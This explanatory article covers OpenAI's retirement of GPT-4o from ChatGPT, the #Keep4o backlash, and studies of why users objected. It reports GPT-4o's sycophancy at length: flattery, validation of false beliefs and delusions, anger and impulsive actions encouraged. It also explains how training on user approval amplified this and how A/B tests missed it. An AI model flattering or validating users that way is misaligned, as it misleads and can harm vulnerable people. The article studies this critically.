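# User resistance to retiring GPT-4o and other older AI models

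## What was GPT-4o, and what was wrong with it?

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, and it also handles images and sound. The American company OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application, for 451 days. Wu (2026) calculated that figure from OpenAI's records in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* and found that, leaving aside the original ChatGPT model, no other model had been the default for longer. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some users objected so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and a campaign under the hashtag #Keep4o pressed OpenAI to keep it. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

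GPT-4o had a well-documented tendency toward what researchers call sycophancy. It flattered its users, agreed with them and endorsed their ideas even when doing so was inaccurate or against their interests. This fault made the dispute over retiring it more serious than the usual complaints about replaced software. Doctors have linked the model to psychotic delusions in some users, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026. Other users credit it with helping them through the worst periods of their lives.

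### One name, many versions

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model, but ChatGPT's users never had GPT-4o's weights and used it through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could change the weights at any time and keep the name. The dated entries in its *Model Release Notes* show that it did so repeatedly.

| Date | Change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, as OpenAI described it |
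|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | A version that users "tend to prefer" |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and of memory |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing, for paying users |
| 29 January 2025 | Newer knowledge, better handling of images, more emoji |
| 27 March 2025 | "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" |
| 25 April 2025 | Changes to memory and problem-solving, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" |
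| 29 April 2025 | Reversal of the update of 25 April |

In the August 2024 entry, OpenAI said it made the change because of user preference, and admitted that it could not yet describe exactly how the new answers differed from the old ones. So user preferences were already influencing GPT-4o eight months before the trouble of April 2025.

Developers' software uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which is separate from the ChatGPT app. The API offers dated, fixed versions called snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, and aliases, which are names whose underlying version OpenAI can change. In the thread *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer's listing shows the alias "gpt-4o" pointing to the snapshot of 6 August 2024, although a newer one from 20 November 2024 existed. Another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, gave developers the version then running in ChatGPT. When OpenAI updated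 the app in March 2025, it put the new version behind that alias and announced plans for a dated snapshot within weeks. Wu found that no such snapshot had appeared as of August 2026. The GPT-4o that people knew from the app in the summer of 2025 therefore never had a fixed version in the API, and the snapshots that remained there after it was gone are older models.

Three more terms recur in the dispute. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn. OpenAI lets developers keep using a deprecated model until its shutdown date, which is 14 January 2027 for the last two GPT-4o text snapshots. Retirement is the withdrawal itself, and a company can retire a model from one service while another still offers it. A rollback replaces a faulty update with an earlier version, including any faults that version had.

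### How users' approval can make a model agreeable

Definitions of sycophancy vary in breadth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) includes any endorsement of a claim, preference or self-assessment where the context calls for correction or resistance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on GPT-4o describes sycophancy as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. The broader definitions fit GPT-4o better because much of what its users complained about was praise, which seldom contains a claim that anyone can check.

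The tendency comes from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published on 2 May 2025, describes the procedure. Engineers begin with a base model pre-trained on text and fine-tune it on a broad set of good answers written by people and existing models. Then they apply reinforcement learning. For each of a great many prompts, the model generates answers, a set of reward signals scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so.

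A model can learn to praise people without a rule telling it to, because training shifts its weights towards praise if answers containing praise score slightly higher on average. OpenAI's reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. How much each signal counts shapes the resulting model.

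Some training signals track the truth directly, such as a test of whether generated code runs, but signals from people's preferences do not. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward r to each answer so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B). In the ideal case, reinforcement learning then yields a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward.

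In a hypothetical example, a user holds a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct him. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer the agreeing answer, which makes its reward one unit higher than the correction's. If the model agreed 30% of the time before this training, it will agree 54% of the time after training with β = 1, and 76% with β = 2. Only the training pressure, β, differs between the two cases. A model that had agreed just 1% of the time would reach about 3% and 7%. This training amplifies a preference already present in the ratings, and the change in percentage points is largest when the model often gave both answers beforehand. Had the raters preferred the correction, the same training would have made the model less sycophantic. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration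 they considered.

Real raters favour agreeable answers less than the invented ones do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, graded samples from three public collections of human preferences. In the first, HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers for the company Anthropic. They preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two were tied in the rest. The more agreeable answer led by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and by only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault. These results weaken the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn it from them.

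But they do not rule it out. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. Chatbot Arena's voters choose the answer they personally like, much as ChatGPT's users do when they rate one, so the Chatbot Arena result is probably more relevant to a company that trains on its own users' reactions.

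ChatGPT collects users' reactions to its answers through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users are rating assessments of their own plans, opinions or grievances, and they do so before any advice has had time to turn out well or badly. Someone who holds a false belief has little reason to mark down an answer that confirms it.

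### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company said the version combined better use of users' feedback, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. The changes included an additional reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings had probably amplified the shift.

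OpenAI was more cautious about the role of memory. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This makes it plausible that memory worsened sycophancy in the April version, but does not prove it.

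Before launching a model, OpenAI tested it in several ways. It ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of problems, from mathematics to chat and personality, and safety evaluations that focused mainly on harm a malicious user might do with the model. Staff who knew the Model Spec well also talked to the model at length, which the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

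The April candidate generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no measurements to support their doubts because its launch process didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

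*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the same events from inside the company. Engineers built many candidates and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users extravagantly. Staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, and OpenAI released HH anyway.

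An A/B test of this kind was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had just trained the model more heavily on whether users liked it. The more the training had overshot towards pleasing people, the better the result was likely to look. The testers' complaint was the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, describes the decision to trust the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers as the biggest mistake.

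Users outside the test group quickly complained of unearned praise, and some tested how far the chatbot's flattery would go. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT told him he might be closer to that than he realised. OpenAI listed worse effects than flattery, saying the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced the update as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality", but he also conceded, as The Decoder reported, that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively.

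Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This softened the model's behaviour at once. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours; free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day, The Decoder (2025) reported.

OpenAI first explained itself in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Within days it published a post-mortem that promised changes. OpenAI would treat faults of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even where the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy evaluations to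 the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI said it had also learned that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen nearly as much a year earlier.

A month later OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. This was a different kind of fault and easier to measure, but the withdrawal suggests that the company had become more willing to reverse a bad release and to say so publicly.

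### What the rollback left in place

The rollback removed HH, but the version that replaced it was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to the late March version, known internally as GG, which was one of the updates Altman meant when he wrote that "the last couple of" them had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that it did not want to lose. The company therefore accepted milder sycophancy to keep a more capable model, which hundreds of millions of people went on using by default.

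Signs of trouble appeared before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The April update cannot have caused those conversations, and some may have involved versions older than GG, which came out only at the end of March.

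The thumbs-up signal doesn't fully explain the lasting fault. Willison was surprised that April 2025 appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings in this way, but users' tastes had also shaped the model by other means. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by To Vima, that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. Removing one faulty mixture of signals left that method in place. Experts told Fortune (2025) at the time that the problem extended across the industry and had no easy fix, and that a full remedy would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

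OpenAI's goals for ChatGPT may also have contributed to the fault. Over the years, its Model Behavior team had changed ChatGPT's voice from that of a cautious robot to that of a warm, empathetic friend. Warmth is different from sycophancy, but training a model to be warm can also make it sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than that of models whose rules played those values down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Values picked at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

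GPT-4o's two faults are easy to confuse, and both sides of the later argument can gain from confusing them. The acute sycophancy of the April update was obvious enough for strangers to mock after one exchange, and it was gone in less than a week. People could later ask for GPT-4o back without wanting that version. The lasting sycophancy was a subtler habit of validation that many people found pleasant, and it could do most damage in long, intimate conversations with people who were already unwell. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5's release, treats the two separately. It describes the over-agreeable update as a closed episode and the other problem as continuing work. It concedes that there had been instances, rare by the company's account, in which "our 4o model fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

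The evidence for the lasting fault up to that point was what OpenAI had admitted and what its staff had told reporters. It shows more clearly that the fault existed than how large it was, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries do describe GPT-5 as less validating. It is also uncertain how much OpenAI toned GPT-4o down after April. The company had announced plans to steer the model away from sycophancy through its training and system prompts, and by August it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback. But its release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o between the rollback and the arrival of GPT-5, a 12 May adjustment to make sure the model called the image-generation tool when a user wanted a picture. Unless OpenAI made changes it did not announce, the GPT-4o that users lost on 7 August 2025 was essentially the late March version.

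## How was GPT-4o removed, restored and removed again?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first removal, on 7 August 2025, lasted a few days for subscribers but was permanent for free users. The second, on 13 February 2026, has not been reversed. The dates in the table apply only to the ChatGPT app, because OpenAI ran the API on a separate timetable.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who could choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
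|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 and removed the older models | Enterprise and Edu customers, for 60 days |
| 8 August | Promised to bring GPT-4o back | No change |
| 9–10 August | Added a setting that reveals GPT-4o | Also Plus subscribers who turned the setting on |
| 12 August | Put GPT-4o back in the menu by default | All paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced the retirement | No change |
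| 13 February | Removed GPT-4o from the app | Organisations, inside custom GPTs only |
| 3 April | Ended that exception | Nobody |

### Five days in August

Until August 2025, ChatGPT's paying users chose from a menu of models such as 4o, o3 and o4-mini. Altman called this menu a "very confusing mess" in a briefing before GPT-5's launch (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). A company spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace all the other models "so users don't have to pick depending on each task". Neither mentioned GPT-4o's sycophancy, although OpenAI had admitted three days earlier that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion.

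OpenAI's launch-day notes listed eight models for retirement, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. The old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, with no deprecation period, and existing conversations moved to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Reports differ on who was exempt. VentureBeat reported that only Enterprise and Edu customers kept the old models, for 60 days. BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade* adds subscribers to Pro, the most expensive individual plan, and Team, the plan for small groups, who were to reach the old models through a setting. Neither article lists free users or Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, as exempt.

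Altman and his colleagues held a Reddit question session about GPT-5 the next day, Friday 8 August, but GPT-4o was the biggest recurring theme. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and Altman answered that the company was "working on something now", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. At about noon in California, he wrote that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus users and "watch usage to determine how long to support it", a promise he repeated on X that day. In another post he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even if GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

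The promise took effect over the weekend. Plus subscribers could get GPT-4o, but no other old model, by switching on "Show legacy models" in their settings. On Tuesday 12 August Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users. A second setting brought back other old models except GPT-4.5, which OpenAI kept for Pro subscribers because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the processors that run the models. In the same post Altman wrote of GPT-4o, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Campaigners later held this commitment against him.

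Press reports date GPT-4o's return anywhere from 8 to 13 August because they describe different steps. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) covered Altman's promise to bring the model back on the day he made it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* places the promise on Sunday 10 August, when the setting was already appearing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) treats the announcement on Tuesday 12 August as the return. The 13 August date probably comes from time zones, because BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* says Altman posted on Tuesday but shows his post with Wednesday's date.

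Free users never got GPT-4o back, and paying users had to select it. Almost everyone had used it by default before its removal. OpenAI announced no change to GPT-4o's behaviour when it brought the model back.

### GPT-5's own faults

Part of the anger in August was about GPT-5's faulty launch rather than the loss of GPT-4o. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models, some fast and cheap and others slower and better at reasoning, and a program called a router chose between them for each message. Altman said the router was down for "a chunk of the day" at launch and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. OpenAI also adjusted the point at which the router switched to a slower model. People who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on the first day may have been using GPT-5 while its router was broken.

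Some people disliked the router even when it worked, because they could no longer tell which model had answered. Some suspected OpenAI of sending their messages to cheaper models to save money. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman he believed, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes split a single query between models that then gave contradictory answers. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, thought the real disappointment was that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

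Plus subscribers also complained about short answers and about reaching their usage limits too quickly. The limits mattered more because OpenAI had just removed the other models. The company doubled the Plus limits and then capped GPT-5's reasoning model at 3,000 messages a week. It promised to show which model was answering, and on 12 August it let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Altman also promised a warmer tone for GPT-5 and warned of shortages of computing capacity in the week ahead (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*).

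The August backlash is poor evidence of how many people were attached to GPT-4o specifically, because some users wanted that model back, others wanted their old limits or a working product, and many probably wanted several of these. The mix of complaints also gave OpenAI a good reason to act quickly. Restoring one old model was a concession it could make within days, while improving the router and making GPT-5 more likeable would take longer.

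Over the next two weeks, Altman wrote on X that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". At a dinner with reporters he said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," and that OpenAI had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day, according to OODA Loop. He told Platformer that only "a very small percentage" of users had a parasocial relationship with a model, a one-sided emotional bond like those fans form with celebrities. But Futurism quotes him saying that hundreds of millions of others, who had no such relationship, had got used to a chatbot that was supportive and would "validate certain things".

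### The announcement of January 2026

GPT-4o then stayed in the menu for six months, though from September OpenAI sent some of its conversations to other models. On 29 January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It would withdraw the original GPT-5 on the same day, as it had already announced.

OpenAI wrote that it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were. The company considered the transition complete now that these features were available and nearly all usage was on GPT-5.2. As in August, it did not cite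 sycophancy or harm to users as a reason.

OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #Keep4o campaign called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and said that OpenAI had not given the "plenty of notice" it had promised. The campaigners were right about the notice. Altman had never said how long it would be, and subscribers had known since August that the reprieve depended on usage, but nobody outside the company knew when it would end. On 28 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company gave longer notice for two other models, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, and described both as older models with limited usage. Judging by public protest, GPT-4o had a more devoted following than either.

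### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI justified the retirement partly by stating that "only 0.1% of users" were "still choosing GPT‑4o each day". It did not say how many people that was. News reports often put the number at 800,000, applying the daily percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. If the 0.1% refers to daily users, the number would be lower, because fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than over a week.

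Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, used an estimate of 100 million daily users to convert OpenAI's 0.1% into about 100,000 people. The method is sound, but 100 million is too low to fit OpenAI's own figures. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. Each of them opened ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so the daily average was at least a seventh of 900 million, or about 129 million. The maximum is 900 million, if every weekly user came every day. OpenAI's 0.1% is therefore between about 129,000 and 900,000 people a day.

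Most ChatGPT users could not have chosen GPT-4o because they did not pay. Its share among subscribers is a fairer measure of its popularity, and OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers on the same date. The middle row of the table is based on the illustrative assumption that the average weekly user opens the app on three days a week.

| Days a week the average weekly user opens ChatGPT | Users on an average day | People choosing GPT-4o that day | As a share of 50 million subscribers |
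|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the minimum) | 129 million | 129,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 386 million | 386,000 | 0.8% |
| 7 (the maximum) | 900 million | 900,000 | 1.8% |

These shares are about 3 to 18 times OpenAI's percentage. Adding the more than 9 million paying business users that OpenAI also reported would lower them by about 15%, but two other corrections would raise them. First, some of the 50 million subscribers were on Go, a cheaper plan that, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, was not among those with a model menu in March 2026. Go's share of the total is unknown, though Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that the company expected the $8 plan to bring in most of its growth. Second, not every subscriber opens the app every day. If only half of the 50 million both had a model menu and used ChatGPT on a given day, the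 shares in the table would double, to between 0.5% and 3.6%.

Even the highest of these figures is a small minority, so OpenAI was right that most people had moved on, though not all of them entirely by choice. A petition of 2 February objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, that they had to switch back by hand, and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. A daily share also undercounts occasional users, since someone who used GPT-4o only on Sundays would be counted on one day in seven. Altman had said in August that usage would decide whether OpenAI kept the model, but usage was affected by the default settings and price, which OpenAI controlled.

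### The second removal

The protest grew quickly after the announcement. When Altman appeared on the live podcast TBPN on 6 February, its co-host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not discuss the retirement directly, but said relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". Subscribers posted screenshots of their cancellations. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which relays reporting by Wired, some users in China, who rely on VPNs because the government blocks ChatGPT, wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank.

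The main petition, on Change.org, had more than 21,000 signatures by 17 February (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*). It started in April 2025, before the first removal, so the total combines two waves of protest. By 11 October 2026 it had reached 23,930, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The petition of 2 February, which asked OpenAI to release the model's weights for research, had only 472. Signing a petition takes less effort than subscribing, but even the larger total is a little under a fifth of the lowest estimate of GPT-4o's daily users, so most of the people still choosing the model in January apparently did not sign.

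OpenAI removed GPT-4o on Friday 13 February as planned. Mint, an Indian newspaper, says Saturday, perhaps because of the time difference. From then on, old conversations opened with newer models. Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up with users' own instructions and files. People who used GPT-4o for conversation on a Plus plan got no extension. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a help page, gives no reason for the business and education extension, but organisations that have built tools around a model need time to test a replacement.

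On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, carrying signs and several hundred paper cranes. One participant wrote afterwards that they had made their demands and left nothing behind. 量子位 describes GPT-4o's return in August 2025 as the campaign's only victory.

### Why OpenAI did not reverse itself again

OpenAI has not explained why it reversed the removal in August but not in February. The difference in scale is probably the main reason. The first removal took away the default model of a service with about 700 million weekly users, many of whom had never chosen a model. The second affected at most 900,000 people a day, all of them subscribers who were used to selecting GPT-4o from a menu. OpenAI had made the model much easier to remove by restoring it only for subscribers in August.

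The timing was also better for OpenAI. In August people lost GPT-4o on the day its replacement was malfunctioning, but by February GPT-5.2 had been in use for some time. Some users still disliked its manner. Mint quotes a subscriber who found it patronising, and OpenAI promised in its announcement to work on "overly cautious or preachy responses". But these users could adjust the model's manner, and they didn't also have usage limits or a broken router to complain about. Two weeks' notice was too short, but it removed the complaint that had united critics in August, when people woke up to find the model gone.

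The threats to cancel posed little financial risk to OpenAI. If everyone who chose GPT-4o each day had paid $240 a year for Plus and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost between $31 million and $216 million a year. SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, and even the higher loss is about 1% of that. Some of those users paid $200 a month for Pro, which would raise the loss, but many would have stayed, which would lower it more. OpenAI wrote in its post of 27 February that subscriber growth had accelerated since the start of the year, so any cancellations were too few to reverse that growth.

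Keeping GPT-4o in service had meanwhile become riskier. By February 2026 OpenAI faced several lawsuits over deaths in which the families' complaints named the model, and continuing to offer it could have led to more. Small cites the lawsuits and low usage as background to the retirement. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the lawsuits, and it is not publicly known how much they influenced the decision.

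## Who objected to losing GPT-4o, and on what grounds?

OpenAI has published little about the people who were still choosing GPT-4o in January 2026, so most of what is known about the objectors comes from their own posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studies English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around the first removal. Wu follows the same hashtag in 38 languages over eight months, a period that includes both removals. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compares Japanese and English reactions during the first two days. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measures opinion in 20 Reddit communities devoted to AI before and after major model releases, whether or not anyone there was campaigning.

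| Study | Posts | Period | Who sorted the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 | 6–14 August 2025 | Two researchers, and a program that searched for set phrases |
| Wu | 61,846 | August 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-4o mini, a smaller model of the same family |
| Naito | 150 | 8–9 August 2025 | One researcher, with GPT-5 as second coder |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | 668,063 | October 2022 to December 2025 | Language models, tested against human labels |

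The percentages in these studies are shares of posts, and a few people wrote many of them. Lai's collection comes from 381 accounts. Ten of them wrote 416 posts, or 28% of the total, and the busiest wrote 79. More than half of the accounts posted only once. Wu's 6,270 accounts averaged just under ten posts each. Many of the messages were appeals to Altman, who received 231 of the 598 replies in Lai's collection. OpenAI's account received 60.

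### Companionship and work

Two researchers read every post in Lai's collection and marked it with whichever of ten labels applied. Lai groups their findings into instrumental dependency, which is reliance on a particular model for work or other practical tasks, and relational attachment, which is an emotional bond with a model that the user experiences as a friend, partner or companion. About 27% of the posts (402) showed relational attachment and about 13% (192) showed instrumental dependency, with 93 posts showing both. Most posts (59%) received no label, presumably because many were slogans or bare demands.

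The 13% of posts classed as instrumental dependency probably overstates how much of the protest was about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, received the label for productivity and automated tasks. Another 143 received a label for users who felt valued or understood by the model, which Lai's codebook also lists under instrumental dependency. Those two labels and a single post about relying on the model for decisions add up to 199, and since a post could carry several labels, they could well account for all 192 posts in the category. The codebook lists a third large label, one-sided emotional bonding, under the same heading, but 325 posts received it, so the published total must leave it out. If this reading is right, about seven in ten of the 192 posts had no productivity label.

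Some people had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and developing ways of prompting it that suited their projects, and GPT-5 did not respond to the same prompts in the same way. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". These users may have been less likely to join a hashtag campaign, because they could try a competitor's model or, if they could program, call an older GPT-4o snapshot through the API. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that Reddit complaints about broken writing and coding routines rose after GPT-5's release, as did complaints about a lost companion.

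Posts about companionship were more intense, and many concerned a specific character. One user said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who called GPT-4o Hugh, regretted not having had a chance to say goodbye. Others credited the model with relieving anxiety or depression. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that members had developed a vocabulary for the differences between models. About 22% of their discussions of models were about personality changes they noticed even within a supposedly stable version. In the community studied in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), posts reacting to model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations when GPT-5 arrived, and posts sharing creative work fell by 0.69.

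Wu's larger collection shows a similar ranking, with reasons spread more evenly. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% cited the model's manner or the quality of its answers, and 11% cited practical help or the shared history built up through long use. Most posts in the last group also cited trust or the relationship. Usefulness and attachment were often hard to separate, because someone who has spent a year writing a novel with a chatbot may miss both the help and the company.

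Naito sorted each post in a small sample into one of six categories and found attachment much more often in Japanese posts (58 of 74, or 78%) than in English ones (29 of 76, or 38%). English speakers more often joked, insulted OpenAI or criticised its conduct. Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to define themselves through relationships and English-speaking users through independence. That explanation cannot be tested with 150 posts from two days, especially because English speakers come from dozens of countries and nearly a third of the English posts were in-jokes, memes or otherwise impossible to classify.

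Naito's method may also have raised the Japanese figure, because it put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category and Japanese posts were more often ambiguous in emotional tone. But this cannot account for the whole gap. Thirty Japanese posts would have to change category to bring the rate down to the English one, and Naito and GPT-5 disagreed on only 27 posts across both languages. If the difference is real, Lai's English-only collection understates how much of the wider campaign was about attachment.

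### Having no choice

Lai argues that people were upset to lose the model, and that losing the choice of model turned their separate complaints into a movement. To test this, Lai used a program to score every post from 0 to 3 based on phrases about lost choice. A post scored 1 for describing a sudden change ("without warning"), 2 for saying that users could no longer choose, and 3 for coercive language such as "forced" or "yanked away". Lai used a separate list of phrases to identify rights-based protest, meaning talk of users' rights, consent, democracy or control.

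| Language of lost choice | Posts | With rights-based protest | With grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The jump to 51.6% is based on only 16 of 31 posts. Even if 31 different people had written them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, and some accounts posted dozens of times. Lai kept the two lists of phrases separate, but they are close in meaning. The examples of coercive language include "removed without consent" and those of rights-based protest include "consent", so a single phrase might count towards both. Lai calls the pattern suggestive and claims only an association.

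The study's accuracy check gives Lai's argument better support. The two researchers also scored the posts by hand, and the phrase search caught only about a tenth of the posts in which they saw any complaint of lost choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that they saw such a complaint in roughly 670 posts, or 45% of the collection, and an explicit or coercive one in about 340 (23%). The 45% is a generous count, since it includes people who merely said that the model had vanished without warning. Even so, it makes lost choice a more common theme than attachment, and the 1,410 posts in the table's top row include hundreds of complaints that the search missed.

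Psychologists call this reactance: people who feel that someone has openly taken away a freedom try to get it back, and often want it more than before. It would explain why people campaigned for a menu that most had ignored. Wu's data suggest that this objection was partly independent of other complaints. Of the posts that cited users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision, 34% gave no other reason, compared with 11% of those that cited GPT-4o's manner or the quality of its answers. In their posts, at least, some people objected to how OpenAI had behaved without professing any bond with the model.

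### What the campaign asked for

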